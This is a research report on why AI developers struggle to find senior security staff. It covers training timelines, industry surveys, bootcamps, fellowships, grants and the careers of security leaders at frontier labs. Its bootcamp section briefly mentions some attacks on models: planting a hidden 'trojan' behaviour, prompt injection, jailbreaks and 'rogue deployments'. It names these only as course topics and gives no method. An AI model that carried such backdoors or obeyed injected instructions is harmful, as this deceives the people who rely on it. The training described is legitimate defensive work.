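Suppose an alarm goes off because a server is sending out far more data than usual. The cause could be theft or a rescheduled backup. Cutting the server off would stop a thief but might ruin a week of someone's work. A responder who has seen many backups can often tell which it is within minutes, while a beginner who has read the same books may not know what to check first.

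People mostly learn to handle serious incidents by making decisions during them and finding out whether they were right, and these incidents are rare. If it takes five of them to develop sound judgement (an invented figure), someone needs five years at a company that has one a year, but only five months at a company large enough to have one a month. This is a good reason to train at a large technology company, as Zabel and Muehlhauser recommended. Between serious incidents, beginners have traditionally developed technical judgement by sorting alarms and investigating minor incidents, according to SANS's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), a survey report from a company that sells security training.

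Somebody also has to check the beginner's work. If a nonprofit's only security expert spends a day a week on each of two juniors, the organisation loses 40% of its expert's time. A company with twenty experts could train the same two juniors using 2% of its experts' time. Even ordinary employers struggle to train people. When SANS asked what got in the way, 60% of organisations named lack of time and 54% named budgets. ISC2, which certifies security professionals, surveyed 16,029 of them for *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025). A quarter said their organisations had put underqualified or inexperienced people into roles because of skills shortages.

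80,000 Hours warns that people working in AI security may have colleagues with no security experience, so a newcomer may have nobody at work who can check what they do. More courses wouldn't change this. Zeltser, who writes about security careers, thinks there are already plenty of ways to train, and that the hard part is getting a first job in which to use and build on that training.

Trust is another obstacle. Clinton limited the book club to publicly known attacks and planned to avoid confidential cases from private organisations. The rule was sensible, but members couldn't study incidents that companies keep private, whereas his trainees at Google could watch real reviews. An AI developer guarding its model weights has even more reason to be careful. It will prefer someone with a record of keeping secrets, and a newcomer can't build that record until someone trusts them with confidential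 information.

A government security clearance can help, but a lack of cleared staff seems to hold back few ordinary employers. In a SANS survey, fewer than one in ten organisations named it as the main obstacle to closing their skills gap. Most of those organisations probably don't hold anything that a state would spend years trying to steal, so the survey is weak evidence about AI labs.

The last difficulty is judging candidates. An employer without security experts can't easily recognise one, as Open Philanthropy's failed search showed. In SANS's survey, 64% of respondents used certificates to check people's skills. SANS thinks certificates help people show their ability to those without deep technical knowledge, but GIAC, its partner in the survey, sells them. Hans, the disappointed security consultant, guessed that he could pass a GIAC exam with 115 questions and a pass mark of 70% in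 a couple of tries without knowing much. Almost all his colleagues had similar certificates, and he wasn't impressed by their abilities.

Once an organisation has one good expert, that person can judge the next candidate and supervise a junior. The first hire is therefore the hardest to make, and a newcomer is least suited to that role.

### Three starting dates

A rough calculation shows how long all this takes. The starting dates are June 2019, when Zabel and Muehlhauser published their call, April 2023, when Clinton's club was due to begin, and June 2026, the date of 80,000 Hours' AI security review. The durations are assumptions:

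- A new graduate works as an engineer for three years before starting security training, which is roughly what Clinton asked for.
- The training takes 18 months, as it did on Clinton's team.
- A senior person has ten years' experience, the bottom of the range SANS uses for "senior".

It isn't obvious whether years of general engineering should count towards the ten years, so the table shows the result both ways. "Engineer" means someone who already had three years' practice on the starting date.

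| Start | Background | Working security engineer | Senior, if all engineering counts | Senior, if only security counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Engineer | December 2020 | June 2026 | June 2029 |
| June 2019 | New graduate | December 2023 | June 2029 | June 2032 |
| April 2023 | Engineer | October 2024 | April 2030 | April 2033 |
| April 2023 | New graduate | October 2027 | April 2033 | April 2036 |
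| June 2026 | Engineer | December 2027 | June 2033 | June 2036 |
| June 2026 | New graduate | December 2030 | June 2036 | June 2039 |

By October 2026, only the engineers who started as soon as they read the 2019 post could be senior, and only by the generous count. Nobody in the table who started in 2023 becomes senior before 2030. For a student just beginning a four-year degree, each date is four years later than the graduate's.

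The 18 months may be too short for someone without Google's teachers, or too long if the job is a junior one. In a survey of hiring managers by ISC2 (2025), 56% said that entry-level staff typically need four to nine months of training to handle tasks independently. At that rate, a graduate who went straight into a junior security job in June 2019 could have been working independently by March 2020. I don't think this conflicts with Clinton's figure, because a junior can learn to sort alarms long before they can design defences for a cluster that holds model weights.

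The table also assumes that everyone keeps advancing. Clinton said that a typical software career has six steps, and that most people end up around the third and only a handful become executives. He was speaking from experience and had no data, but if he is right, a hundred beginners will produce far fewer than a hundred senior people. Recruiting a thousand beginners in 2026 would give the field more senior people in the 2030s, but none of them would become senior sooner.

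The quickest route is to train people who already have experience in a field close to security. An engineer with ten years' experience who began Clinton's full programme in April 2023 would have finished in October 2024. They would still be fairly new to security, but they would know how large systems fail and how to lead a project. Coefficient Giving later found that such mid-career engineers were the scarce group.

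### What employers ask for

In *Senior Software Security Engineer*, a job advert from around January 2026, Anthropic asks for "5-15+ years" of software engineering on critical systems but sets no minimum number of years in security. The job pays $320,000 to $405,000 and includes mentoring other engineers and helping the security team hire and grow.

Based only on years of experience, the table's 2019 engineer could have applied from June 2021 and the 2019 graduate from June 2024, well before either would be senior by SANS's definition. But the job also requires deep expertise in working out likely threats and a proven ability to lead security projects across several teams, which five years of ordinary programming wouldn't provide. An interest in AI safety is also listed, so motivation helps, but it is one of a dozen items. Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every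 requirement. This is a single advert for a senior post, so it can't show how often AI developers hire juniors.

The surveys cover employers of all kinds, and they mostly support the idea that experience is scarce. Only 4% of SANS's respondents found entry-level jobs the hardest to fill, and 6% chose jobs needing two to five years' experience. Another 23% chose mid-level jobs, 22% senior jobs and 27% jobs for experts with at least 15 years' experience, while 18% found every level equally hard. More than half said filling a senior job took at least six months, compared with about a tenth for entry-level jobs.

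ISACA (2025), a professional association, found a smaller difference. In its survey, 38% of respondents said that entry-level jobs took three to six months to fill, and 39% said the same of more experienced roles. Those figures don't cover jobs that took longer than six months, where SANS found the largest gap.

### Most security people came from somewhere else

Outsiders can still become good at security. In ISC2's large survey, 56% of professionals had come from IT. More than a third of all respondents had taken on security duties in an IT job before moving into a security role, and a fifth had moved directly from IT. In ISACA's survey, 46% of respondents said that more than half of their security team came from other fields.

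These surveys reached people who succeeded, so they don't show how many engineers tried and gave up, or how long the others took. But the results fit Clinton's experience at Google. They also suggest whom to recruit. Among the hiring managers ISC2 surveyed, 90% would consider someone with only IT experience, compared with 81% for someone who had only studied IT, computer science or security.

Employers could move more people into security if they paid for the training. ISACA found that only 29% of enterprises had trained staff from other departments to move into security, down from 41% a year earlier, which suggests that employers cause some of the bottleneck themselves.

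### How much of the shortage is about pay?

Some people in the industry think employers exaggerate the shortage. Rothke, in his *Review of "Develop Your Cybersecurity Career Path"*, attributes a large part of the shortage to firms that refuse to pay market rates. Ross (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Entry-Level Cybersecurity Jobs*, found estimates of unfilled jobs ranging from 2.8 million to 4.8 million and concluded that nobody knows the real number.

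Some survey evidence supports Rothke's view. In SANS's survey, 46% of respondents named salary as a hiring problem, while 42% named unqualified candidates. In ISC2's large survey, 33% said their organisations lacked the budget to staff their teams adequately, and 39% reported a hiring freeze in the previous year. However, 73% of the hiring managers in the separate survey by ISC2 (2025) said they had enough money for staff. Low budgets can explain part of the shortage, but most employers don't seem to have that problem.

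An AI developer that offers $405,000 can hire an expert away from a bank. The developer gets its expert within months instead of waiting ten years, although the total number of experts stays the same. Money can therefore largely solve the seniority bottleneck for a rich company, but not for a small nonprofit. Clinton guessed from intuition that someone who left a top technology job for a riskier organisation and returned two years later would lose about $2 million in lifetime earnings. Even half that sum would be hard for a nonprofit to make up. Nonprofits therefore have more reason than frontier developers to train newcomers who will accept less money, but they are also the employers least able to supervise them.

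### AI tools and the first job

AI may shorten or lengthen the time it takes to train a security expert. A tool that explains an alarm and suggests what to check could help a beginner do work that used to need more experience. But it could also take over the routine work that beginners learn from.

SANS's evidence that AI threatens junior training is somewhat muddled. In its survey, 49% of respondents said AI had reduced the time their teams spent on manual analysis. The report also says that 32% saw reductions in security analyst roles, 26% in threat intelligence roles and 22% in incident response, all common places for juniors to start. But the chart's title describes these figures as changes to the tasks in those roles, not cuts to the roles themselves. Two SANS executives said at a conference that the reductions could include hiring freezes and didn't necessarily mean layoffs (SC Media,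 2026). Fewer than one in five respondents said AI was reducing the size of their teams. SANS itself calls the threat "an emerging hypothesis".

In an ISC2 (2026) survey of 856 security professionals, 35% reported less hands-on work, 32% reported more and the rest saw no change. Most (62%) didn't think AI had reduced the need for basic security skills, though they have an obvious interest in saying so. 80% thought it very important to know when to override an AI system's decision.

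Knowing when to override a tool takes the same judgement that juniors used to build by handling routine alarms. Suppose a junior analyst once looked at a hundred alarms a week, and a tool now closes 95 of them. The analyst can spend much longer on the other five, and may learn more from each. But they may never learn what an ordinary week looks like, which makes it harder to notice when the tool has wrongly closed an alarm. The surveys record opinions about this and don't measure how quickly juniors learn with such tools.

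People who start in 2026 have the most to lose if the tools improve quickly. Even an engineer with three years' practice wouldn't be senior before 2033, and by then the junior job they learned in may no longer exist.

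## Which programmes and grants tried to supply security people, and what did they produce?

Most of the organised help for people entering AI security is recent. The 2019 call for security careers came with a sign-up form, and a Facebook group followed six months later. Most bootcamps and fellowships began at the end of 2024 or later. Their notices and grant records cover costs and entry requirements fairly well, but only Anthropic's notice includes figures on who got a job afterwards.

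### Introducing experts to employers

A sign-up form is useful when suitable experts already exist but don't know who needs them. Judging whether the 2019 form worked would require knowing how many people filled it in, how many of them later took a security job that reduced catastrophic risk, and how many would have found that job anyway. 80,000 Hours, which managed the form, gives none of these numbers in its later career reviews. The Google engineer who credited the 2019 post with his rotation may never have filled in the form. The size of the Facebook group would be an even weaker guide, since people often join groups out of curiosity.

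By 2026, people could also get specialist advice on information security careers from the Heron AI Security Initiative (Heron), which both Chaver and 80,000 Hours recommend. An adviser who knows security should be better at telling an engineer who has defended a data centre from someone who has only passed an exam. 80,000 Hours also offers its own advice calls and says it may be able to help people find jobs or funding.

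It would be hard to tell how much these calls achieve, even with a full list of callers and their later jobs. 80,000 Hours describes AI security as a small field where many organisations write papers together or share offices, and word of a good performer gets around quickly. Suppose Heron introduces an engineer to an AI lab in March, and a former colleague would have done the same in May. Heron could truthfully count the hire as a success, but the introduction would only have brought it forward by two months. For an engineer who had never considered working on AI, a call could bring the move forward by years.

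### Six bootcamps and fellowships

Other programmes try to teach people skills they lack. Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, records one such grant, for a student bootcamp, in *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*. Open Philanthropy also supported the first AI Security Bootcamp, which its organisers advertised in *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* (2025). They advertised the second in the *AI Security Bootcamp Singapore call for applications*. The AI Security Forum, which brings together specialists in AI, security and policy, describes a separate course in *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security*.

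The two fellowships last longer. The effective altruism movement's website lists the *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, and Anthropic advertises a security fellowship among its jobs. A dash in the table means the notice or grant record gives no number.

| Programme | Date and length | Intended participants | Places | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | Grant awarded December 2024; several weeks | Students interested in AI safety | – | $42,807 grant |
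| AI Security Forum bootcamp | Undated; two to six weeks | People who want to use security skills for AI safety, with or without a security background | – | Free, with meals |
| AI Security Bootcamp, London | August 2025; four weeks, the last one optional | AI safety researchers and engineers near the start of learning security | 20 | Free, with travel and accommodation |
| AI Security Bootcamp, Singapore | April 2026; seven days | Mainly security professionals | 10–12 | Free, with accommodation |
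| Heron fellowship | Applications closed around New Year 2026; four months, part-time and mostly remote | Experienced security professionals | – | $1,000–$2,000 for each completed stage |
| Anthropic security fellowship | Cohorts from May 2026; four months, full-time | People with a strong technical background, not necessarily in security | – | $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing |

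### Teaching security to people who know AI

The London participants needed to know how to train or test AI models, and most would have been new to security. They were to start with cryptography, the Linux operating system and network protocols, then study the systems that run AI models, including the outside software those systems rely on. Finally, they would attack the models themselves, for example by planting a "trojan", a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger later. Those who stayed for the optional week would work with a mentor to build a defence or reproduce a well-known attack in a controlled setting.

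Most days of the AI Security Forum's course begin with a discussion of a real break-in and the defence that might have prevented it. Participants spend the rest of the day setting up that defence in a lab. On one day, they discuss the 2011 theft from RSA, a company that makes login tokens, and then set up logins that work only from approved devices. Another day is about remote attestation, in which a chip provides cryptographic proof of what software a computer is running. Without that proof, an intruder could make an infected computer report that it was fine.

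The Forum's sample timetable has about eight hours of teaching and lab work a day, so its ten-day syllabus takes about 80 hours, less than 3% of the roughly 3,100 hours in Clinton's 18-month programme at Google. In 80 hours, a person who can already program may well learn why a stolen password shouldn't work from a stranger's laptop, and how to enforce this. But lab exercises don't involve colleagues with deadlines. At a real company, a researcher may break her laptop the night before an important meeting and beg the help desk for an exception, and an attacker may phone with the same story.

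Someone who finishes a short course is unlikely to be ready to defend a lab against a state, but the course may make them a better AI safety researcher. For example, someone who tests models in a sandbox could apply the training in their current job the following week. This benefit would not show up in a count of new security jobs. The AI Security Forum lists improving one's current work as a purpose of its bootcamp, alongside moving into AI security projects.

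### Following the money for the London bootcamp

Good Ventures lists a grant of $223,134 to Conjecture, an AI safety company, to train twenty people in a four-week AI security bootcamp, or about $11,157 per planned place. The listing doesn't name the bootcamp, but it may be the London one, which had the same length, number of places and funder. The London bootcamp's founder, Pranav Gade, is also a research engineer at Conjecture.

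The Singapore call confirms that the London bootcamp took place. The published plans and the grant record don't show how many people applied, how many of the twenty places the organisers filled, how many participants finished, or how many were working in security a year later. The hardest number to find is how many of the participants who moved into security would have done so without the bootcamp.

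An invented example shows why that last number matters. Suppose eighteen people finished and six were working in security a year later. If none of the six would have moved into security without the grant, it cost about $37,000 per career change. If four of them would have, it cost about $112,000 for each of the other two. If all six would have, the grant produced no extra security people, though some participants may still have become better researchers.

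The organisers could estimate the bootcamp's effect on careers by tracking the applicants they narrowly admitted and those they narrowly rejected. If a third of each group ended up in security, the bootcamp probably made little difference. But each person is 5% of a class of twenty, so a couple of unusual participants could change the result. The organisers would need several classes before they could trust the comparison.

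### Teaching AI to people who know security

The same organisers aimed their second bootcamp, in Singapore, mainly at security professionals, who didn't need to know AI. Their London bootcamp had been for people who knew AI and were new to security. They also cut the course from four weeks to one. The organisers gave no reason in the Singapore call for changing the audience, but both changes fit 80,000 Hours' view that AI is quicker to pick up than security. Security experts can learn much of the AI they need in a week, while newcomers to security would still lack years of practice after a four-week course.

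The Singapore organisers thought existing AI security training for professionals was too narrow because it concentrated on attacks through the model's ordinary interface, such as jailbreaks and "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. They planned to spend one day on these attacks and the other days on threats to the model and its data, sandboxes, RAND's report on model weights, data centres, and using hardware to check whether countries comply with a treaty. One topic was "rogue deployments", copies of a model running without the model owner's permission or oversight.

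Applicants had to fill in a form, complete a short exercise and attend a 30-minute interview. The organisers scheduled the course to end two days before the hacker conference DEF CON Singapore, which made it easier for professionals already coming to the conference to take the course. But the course clashed with all four days of Black Hat Asia, another large security conference.

A participant should finish the course knowing which threats matter most for AI and which labs, governments and research organisations work on them. They won't have seen how a particular lab balances security against its researchers' convenience, and they may never have faced a state attacker. The course can help experts apply skills they already have, but it doesn't show how many such experts exist or would be willing to move.

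Heron's four-month fellowship requires a strong background in security or cryptography but no experience with AI, according to its listing. Fellows work in small teams, with an expert adviser, on a paper, a technical report or a working prototype. They commit 8 to 30 hours a week, or about 140 to 500 hours in total, and can work together at hubs in London, Tel Aviv and San Francisco.

The payments are small for this profession. A fellow who gets $2,000 for a stage of the project can't live on it for long, so the fellowship suits someone who wants to try AI security in the evenings while keeping a job. Fellows can find out whether they like the work without giving up a senior salary. They also end up with a finished project that a future employer can judge, which should help organisations that find it hard to assess security people.

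According to the website, AI wrote the text of the listing. Another listing there, *AI Security Fellowship*, gives the same programme length and payments but a deadline of 3 January 2026 instead of 27 December 2025, so the organisers may have extended it. The application form, which carries the name of Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation, supports the main points. Applicants rank three projects and give their weekly hours and years of experience. Neither the form nor the listings give the number of fellows or describe what they went on to do.

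Unlike some other recent programmes, Anthropic's is open to applicants "regardless of previous experience", though its notice requires fluency in Python and a strong technical background.

### Anthropic's fellowship and its 40%

Anthropic says that over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers and over 40% received a full-time offer. These are the best outcome figures for any of the six programmes, but Anthropic runs the fellowship and wants people to apply. The figures also cover the whole Fellows programme, which includes AI safety research, rather than the security track alone.

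Anthropic doesn't give the number of fellows in the notice, so the 40% could be four people or forty. It also doesn't say how many accepted their offers, or whether any joined the team that protects its systems. Fellows mostly use public models and other outside resources. Anthropic looks for people who want to move into AI safety research, and it wants the security fellows to help defenders use AI to secure code and infrastructure. It could therefore hire every fellow without adding anyone to the team that protects its model weights.

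It is hard to know how many of these people the fellowship helped, because Anthropic selects fellows much as it might select employees, with reference checks, technical tests, interviews and research discussions. Some would probably have got a job there, or somewhere similar, without the fellowship. But a four-month trial may also reveal good candidates whose CVs would have put an employer off. Anthropic can watch fellows work on public models before deciding whether to trust them with confidential ones.

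Anthropic spends roughly $125,000 on each fellow, with about $65,000 going to four months of pay and about $60,000 to computing, before counting the mentors' time. That is about eleven times the cost of a planned place in London. An AI company can afford such training more easily than a small nonprofit can, and if the fellow joins, the company also gets an employee it has already tested.

Anthropic later took rolling applications for cohorts starting in July 2026 and beyond, so it evidently found the programme worth continuing. It chooses fellows who want to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. The fellowship is one of the clearer examples of a frontier developer looking for the motivation that Zabel and Muehlhauser had valued, though Anthropic is looking for it mainly in researchers.

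### Paying for time, and paying for security

People who can't afford to leave a job to take a course may need a grant. Chaver suggested that those without a specific project or job offer apply for Coefficient Giving's career development and transition funding. According to the grants directory Granted AI, the programme is open to people at any career stage who want to work on reducing global catastrophic risk, and the amounts vary. Because it isn't only for security, its total budget is a poor measure of its contribution to this field. A better measure would be how many grants went to people learning security and what those people were doing a few years later.

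A careful search of public grants would still miss some recipients. The Long-Term Future Fund, which effective altruists set up to support work on the distant future, paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000 each (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). But 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. If any of them were training in security, they would not appear in the public list. The fund accepted 37.4% of all applications, but that figure doesn't measure how often a grant led to a job.

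Open Philanthropy also paid organisations to train people. Its *Effective Altruism Israel information security talent development* records $139,228 for a pilot programme but does not describe the training or its results. With the student bootcamp and the grant to Conjecture, that makes about $405,000 for security training, though there may be other security grants. By comparison, the funder recommended about $1.04 million in January 2025 for a single course in machine learning engineering, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*.

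Coefficient Giving now accepts applications to run security workshops and training under its call for capacity-building projects. Chaver said the organisation was interested in funding work such as teaching security engineers about AI risk.

Funders can also make an organisation safer by paying for experts it can't hire itself. Open Philanthropy's *Wavefront Security cybersecurity services* records $206,464 for subsidised security services to nonprofits with "high-impact charitable goals". Longterm Wiki's *Wavefront Security* dates the grant to September 2024. A nonprofit with ten employees may need an expert for only a few weeks a year, so sharing one with other nonprofits makes more sense than training its own. The grant doesn't increase the number of experts, but Wavefront's clients don't have to wait years for a student to become one. The right measure of its results is how many weaknesses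 Wavefront found and its clients fixed, rather than how many people changed career.

### Starting new organisations

80,000 Hours lists Halcyon Futures, Seldon Lab and Coefficient Giving's Navigators Incubator as funders that may support founders in AI security. It thinks that very few security companies work on containing AI systems or defending against attacks by states, and that founders could find customers as AI companies grow and governments adopt new security policies.

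Mike McCormick, the former venture capitalist who founded Halcyon, has worked on grants, investments and new projects since 2022, according to MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*. He and his colleague Matican mentor some of the fellows at MATS, an AI safety research fellowship. Halcyon's interests range from pandemic prevention to AI oversight, and its security topics include protecting model weights and building highly secure computers for AI. Fellows who want to start something need technical skill and knowledge of a relevant field, but they can arrive with rough ideas.

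Halcyon also wants fellows with at least five years' experience in recruiting or similar work to search its database of thousands of people for possible matches with the companies it backs. A fellow could fill a security post this way without anyone learning a new skill. The MATS page doesn't show how much Halcyon has invested in security or how many security people its companies employ.

New organisations also compete with everyone else for the same experts. Suppose five senior engineers leave AI labs to build a better device for stopping model weights from leaving a cluster. The labs initially have five fewer engineers. If four labs later buy the device and it saves each of them the work of two engineers, the labs save the work of eight, a net gain of three. If no lab buys it, the labs have lost five engineers without any benefit, at least until those engineers return.

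Chaver was excited about start-ups partly because they have to persuade customers to use their products. Research organisations had proposed many protections that nobody had yet turned into working technology. But she warned that what customers will pay for now can differ greatly from what SL5 requires. A founder who needs income next year may sell protection against criminals, since more customers want it, and never build protection against states. She suggested that a nonprofit could develop technology for everyone to use, or a consultancy could build a prototype for a client. Both would still need experienced engineers and, Chaver thought, people able to attack their designs as skilfully as a government would.

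## Where did AI developers' security leaders and teams come from?

Most of the people known to have led security at frontier developers came from technology companies or security firms and had years of security experience. Among these leaders, only Jason Clinton, Anthropic's first CISO, has a well-documented tie to the AI safety community, though some of Anthropic's earliest security staff had one too.

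The entries below come from conference biographies, company announcements and press reports. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail, and Meta's row is empty for the same reason. Neither means that the post is vacant or that the person has no such tie.

| Developer | Person | Role and dates | Previous employer | Documented tie to the AI safety community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jason Clinton | First CISO from April 2023; deputy CISO since the second half of 2025 | Google | Invited effective altruists to a security book club |
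| Anthropic | Vitaly Gudanets | CISO from the second half of 2025; late 2026 unconfirmed | Netflix | – |
| OpenAI | Matt Knight | First security hire in 2020; CISO from September 2024; announced his departure in January 2026 | Agitator (co-founder) | – |
| OpenAI | Dane Stuckey | CISO from October 2024, at first jointly with Knight; late 2026 unconfirmed | Palantir | – |
| Google DeepMind | Vijay Bolina | CISO in April 2025; late 2026 unconfirmed | – | – |
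| xAI | "Bruce A." | Works in security; title and dates unconfirmed | X, formerly Twitter | – |
| Meta | – | – | – | – |

Public biographies show where people have worked more reliably than what they believe. A CISO who has worried about AI for a decade may leave that out of a conference biography for a talk on cloud security. Someone who isn't worried about AI may mention safety when joining a company whose official mission is to build safe AI.

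### Anthropic's first security staff

In early 2022, Anthropic's security depended on a few people who moved in effective altruist circles. Ladish recalls a part-time team of himself and Ben Mann. He leaves out Nova DasSarma, perhaps because she spent much of her time on infrastructure or because he was thinking of a slightly different date.

80,000 Hours introduced DasSarma on its podcast as a "computer scientist and polymath" who might have one of the most important jobs in the world. The introduction gave no career history, so it's unclear where she learned security. Her appearance is weak evidence that she belonged to the community, since 80,000 Hours also interviewed Bruce Schneier, who was already famous in the security industry.

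Ladish's ties are much clearer. By his own account, he had spent a couple of years studying catastrophic risks from nuclear weapons and biotechnology, and while at Anthropic he also worked to build up the field of AI security. In his 2022 essay with Heim, he mentioned that Anthropic's security team was hiring. Muehlhauser and Mann gave feedback on the essay.

But Ladish already knew security when he joined Anthropic. He had been a security engineer at Concur Technologies, led security at a cryptocurrency company called Reserve, and started his own consultancy. He nearly fit the description of the person Open Philanthropy had spent sixteen months looking for, someone who understood both security and catastrophic risk. He left Anthropic in 2022.

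### A CISO from Google

When Clinton joined Anthropic in April 2023, he had worked for 24 years, 11 of them in security. He must have entered security around 2012, roughly seven years before Zabel and Muehlhauser published their post. He had worked on ChromeOS and the payment service Android Pay at Google, and had written a book about the programming language Ruby.

For his last three years at Google, he led the team that protected the infrastructure behind the Chrome browser. The team focused on insiders and "advanced persistent threats", the industry's term for patient, well-resourced attackers, many of whom work for governments. An AI developer trying to protect its model weights faces the same two threats, so Anthropic was hiring someone who had already done similar work at a much larger company.

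Clinton was also writing to effective altruists on their forum just before he joined Anthropic. In the invitation to his book club, he called them "our community", which suggests that he counted himself a member. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on new technologies, lists Clinton among its people but doesn't explain the connection. Neither his Foresight nor his Databricks biography describes how Anthropic recruited him. He may have heard about the job through other effective altruists, through colleagues at Google, or from a recruiter who knew nothing about his interest in AI risk.

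### A second CISO from Google, by way of Netflix

Anthropic later hired a more senior executive to lead the team. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Vitaly Gudanets, who had led security at Netflix, would be CISO and that Clinton would stay on as his deputy.

Gudanets probably moved from Netflix to Anthropic in the summer or autumn of 2025, though the report of his move is undated. He joined Netflix in November 2021, according to Billington CyberSecurity Summit, a conference where he spoke. Hill reported in *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix* that he spent nearly four years there, and the article also mentions an event of May 2025.

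Before Netflix, Gudanets spent almost 13 years at Google, where he became vice president of security engineering. He had earlier held technology posts at Symantec, VERITAS, SanDisk and Rainmaker. He and Clinton were both at Google for more than eight years, but it isn't clear that they ever worked together. Another possible connection was Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, who had joined Anthropic's board in May 2025. Hill mentioned both appointments but didn't claim that Hastings had recommended Gudanets.

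Gudanets wrote on LinkedIn that he would strengthen Anthropic's security and "help ensure that AI development happens safely and responsibly". Almost any executive joining Anthropic could have written this, so it is weak evidence of his views. His published biographies focus on his work at Google and Netflix and don't mention effective altruism or AI safety.

Anthropic gave responsibility for security to another outsider, Rahul Patil, whom it hired from the payments company Stripe as chief technology officer. He also oversaw product engineering, computing and data science. Anthropic said at the time that it had over 300,000 business customers. Large customers usually want evidence that a supplier can protect their data, so the company had a commercial reason to hire people with this background, regardless of any concern about catastrophe.

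It is hard to tell whether Gudanets still held the post in late 2026. Databricks listed Clinton as deputy CISO for its 2026 conference, which suggests that someone else was CISO. But in July 2026, the venture capital firm Lightspeed listed Gudanets as an operating partner. Its biography, *Vitaly Gudanets*, went from Netflix to Lightspeed without mentioning Anthropic. Lightspeed notes that most of its operating partners aren't employees, so he could have held both positions. He may have left Anthropic, or Lightspeed may have written the page before he joined Anthropic.

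### OpenAI's first security hire

Matt Knight joined OpenAI in 2020 as its first security hire, according to Storyboard18, a business news site. The company was then a small research lab preparing to release GPT-3. It had held back the weights of GPT-2 the year before, so apparently it employed no one whose main job was security when it decided that model was too dangerous to publish.

Like Ladish, Knight came from a small security business. He had co-founded Agitator, a cybersecurity research and development company, according to *Matthew Knight*, Black Hat's 2024 speaker biography. By then his teams at OpenAI handled IT and privacy as well as security. The biography doesn't mention effective altruism, though Knight joined OpenAI in 2020, when it was a small AGI lab, and may well have had strong opinions about the technology.

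OpenAI promoted Knight to CISO in September 2024. The next month it hired Dane Stuckey to share the position, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Brings On Security Executive Dane Stuckey From Palantir* (2024). Stuckey had spent more than ten years in senior security roles at Palantir, including over six as CISO, as SecurityWeek reported in *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO*.

Palantir sells data analysis software and does a lot of business with the military and other government agencies. As its CISO, Stuckey would have had good reason to prepare for attacks by hostile states, so that experience was relevant to protecting model weights. It was also relevant to selling AI to governments. In *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*, Lazzaro (2024) pointed out that OpenAI had removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 and had since partnered with Carahsoft,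 which helps suppliers sell to the government. Lazzaro acknowledged that Stuckey's appointment might be unrelated.

When he announced the move, Stuckey said that high security standards would protect users, help democratic institutions benefit from AI, and "drive the development of safe AGI for the world". His public reasons therefore included AI safety, along with compliance and trust. But he was repeating OpenAI's official aims, and his career before 2024 included no visible involvement with the community that was urging people to work in security.

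In June of that year, Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, also joined OpenAI's board, SecurityWeek noted. As a board member he doesn't run the security team, but he can ask its leaders difficult questions about state attackers and judge their answers.

### Who runs security at OpenAI now?

When Knight announced his departure on 26 January 2026, Storyboard18 called him OpenAI's CISO. But Fordham University had already described him as a former CISO who was now vice president of security products, in its announcement of a talk called *Fireside Chat: The Year of AI*. The university's page also mistakenly gives Knight's job title to the moderator in one place.

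The university was still probably right about Knight. Storyboard18 itself reported that he had recently been leading security research and product development, including Aardvark, a tool that uses AI to strengthen software's defences. If Knight had moved to products, Stuckey was probably running the company's own security alone before Knight left.

By late 2026, someone from outside OpenAI's security team had taken on part of this work. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, was leading an effort to secure the company's internal systems (*OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, 2026; also published by The Indian Express). They didn't explain how he and the CISO divided the work.

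An AI developer may have a good reason to put a product executive in charge of security. Unlike the adviser in Yudkowsky's dialogue, an executive who already manages the engineers can tell them to make a change. The risk is that the same executive also has to release products, and outsiders can't see which job the executive puts first when the two conflict.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

In April 2025, SANS listed Vijay Bolina as CISO of Google DeepMind. He was building a team of researchers and engineers to deal with security, privacy, abuse and safety risks from new AI systems. He also led research on basic problems in cybersecurity.

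Bolina previously held senior positions in government and business, helping organisations protect critical infrastructure and intellectual property from state hackers. The SANS biography doesn't name those organisations. DeepMind is part of Google, which has a large security organisation, so people outside Bolina's team probably also help protect DeepMind's models.

The evidence about xAI is weaker still. The Org, a website that publishes companies' staff charts, profiles a man it calls Bruce A., who directed security at X and was a senior security manager there when it was Twitter. Elon Musk controlled both X and xAI, so this looks more like a move between related companies than an outside hire. The profile isn't enough to show that he leads xAI's security.

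He had earlier spent ten years at the FBI, where his work included counterintelligence. That experience is useful preparation for dealing with insider threats, and a security bootcamp couldn't provide it. He had also been an intelligence officer in the Marine Corps, a software engineer at Accenture, and chief ranger of a national park in Hawaii.

Zabel and Muehlhauser had predicted that people worried about catastrophe would pay more attention to state attackers than ordinary security experts would. Clinton, Bolina and Bruce A. all dealt with state attackers or foreign spies in conventional jobs, and Stuckey probably did too. The prediction may still hold for the average security expert. But frontier developers don't hire average experts to lead these teams, and they could find people with experience of such threats without looking for altruists.

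### Staff below the top

Biographies of more junior staff are harder to find, and the two available here are of people senior enough to speak or write in public. Shahzeb Jiwani works on risk and cybersecurity at Anthropic. According to *Shahzeb Jiwani*, a profile by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he began as a consultant at Deloitte. He then worked on compliance at Nuna Health, a health technology company, where he dealt with the US health department's security requirements. He later ran security and compliance at Dialpad, a communications company. This conventional route into a corporate security job took about twelve years.

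Dave Aitel joined OpenAI in 2024 with a background in attacking systems. He was a computer scientist at the NSA and then founded and led the security company Immunity, according to his Lawfare biography, *Dave Aitel*. The biography doesn't include his team at OpenAI, so he may be studying what AI can do for hackers and defenders rather than protecting the company.

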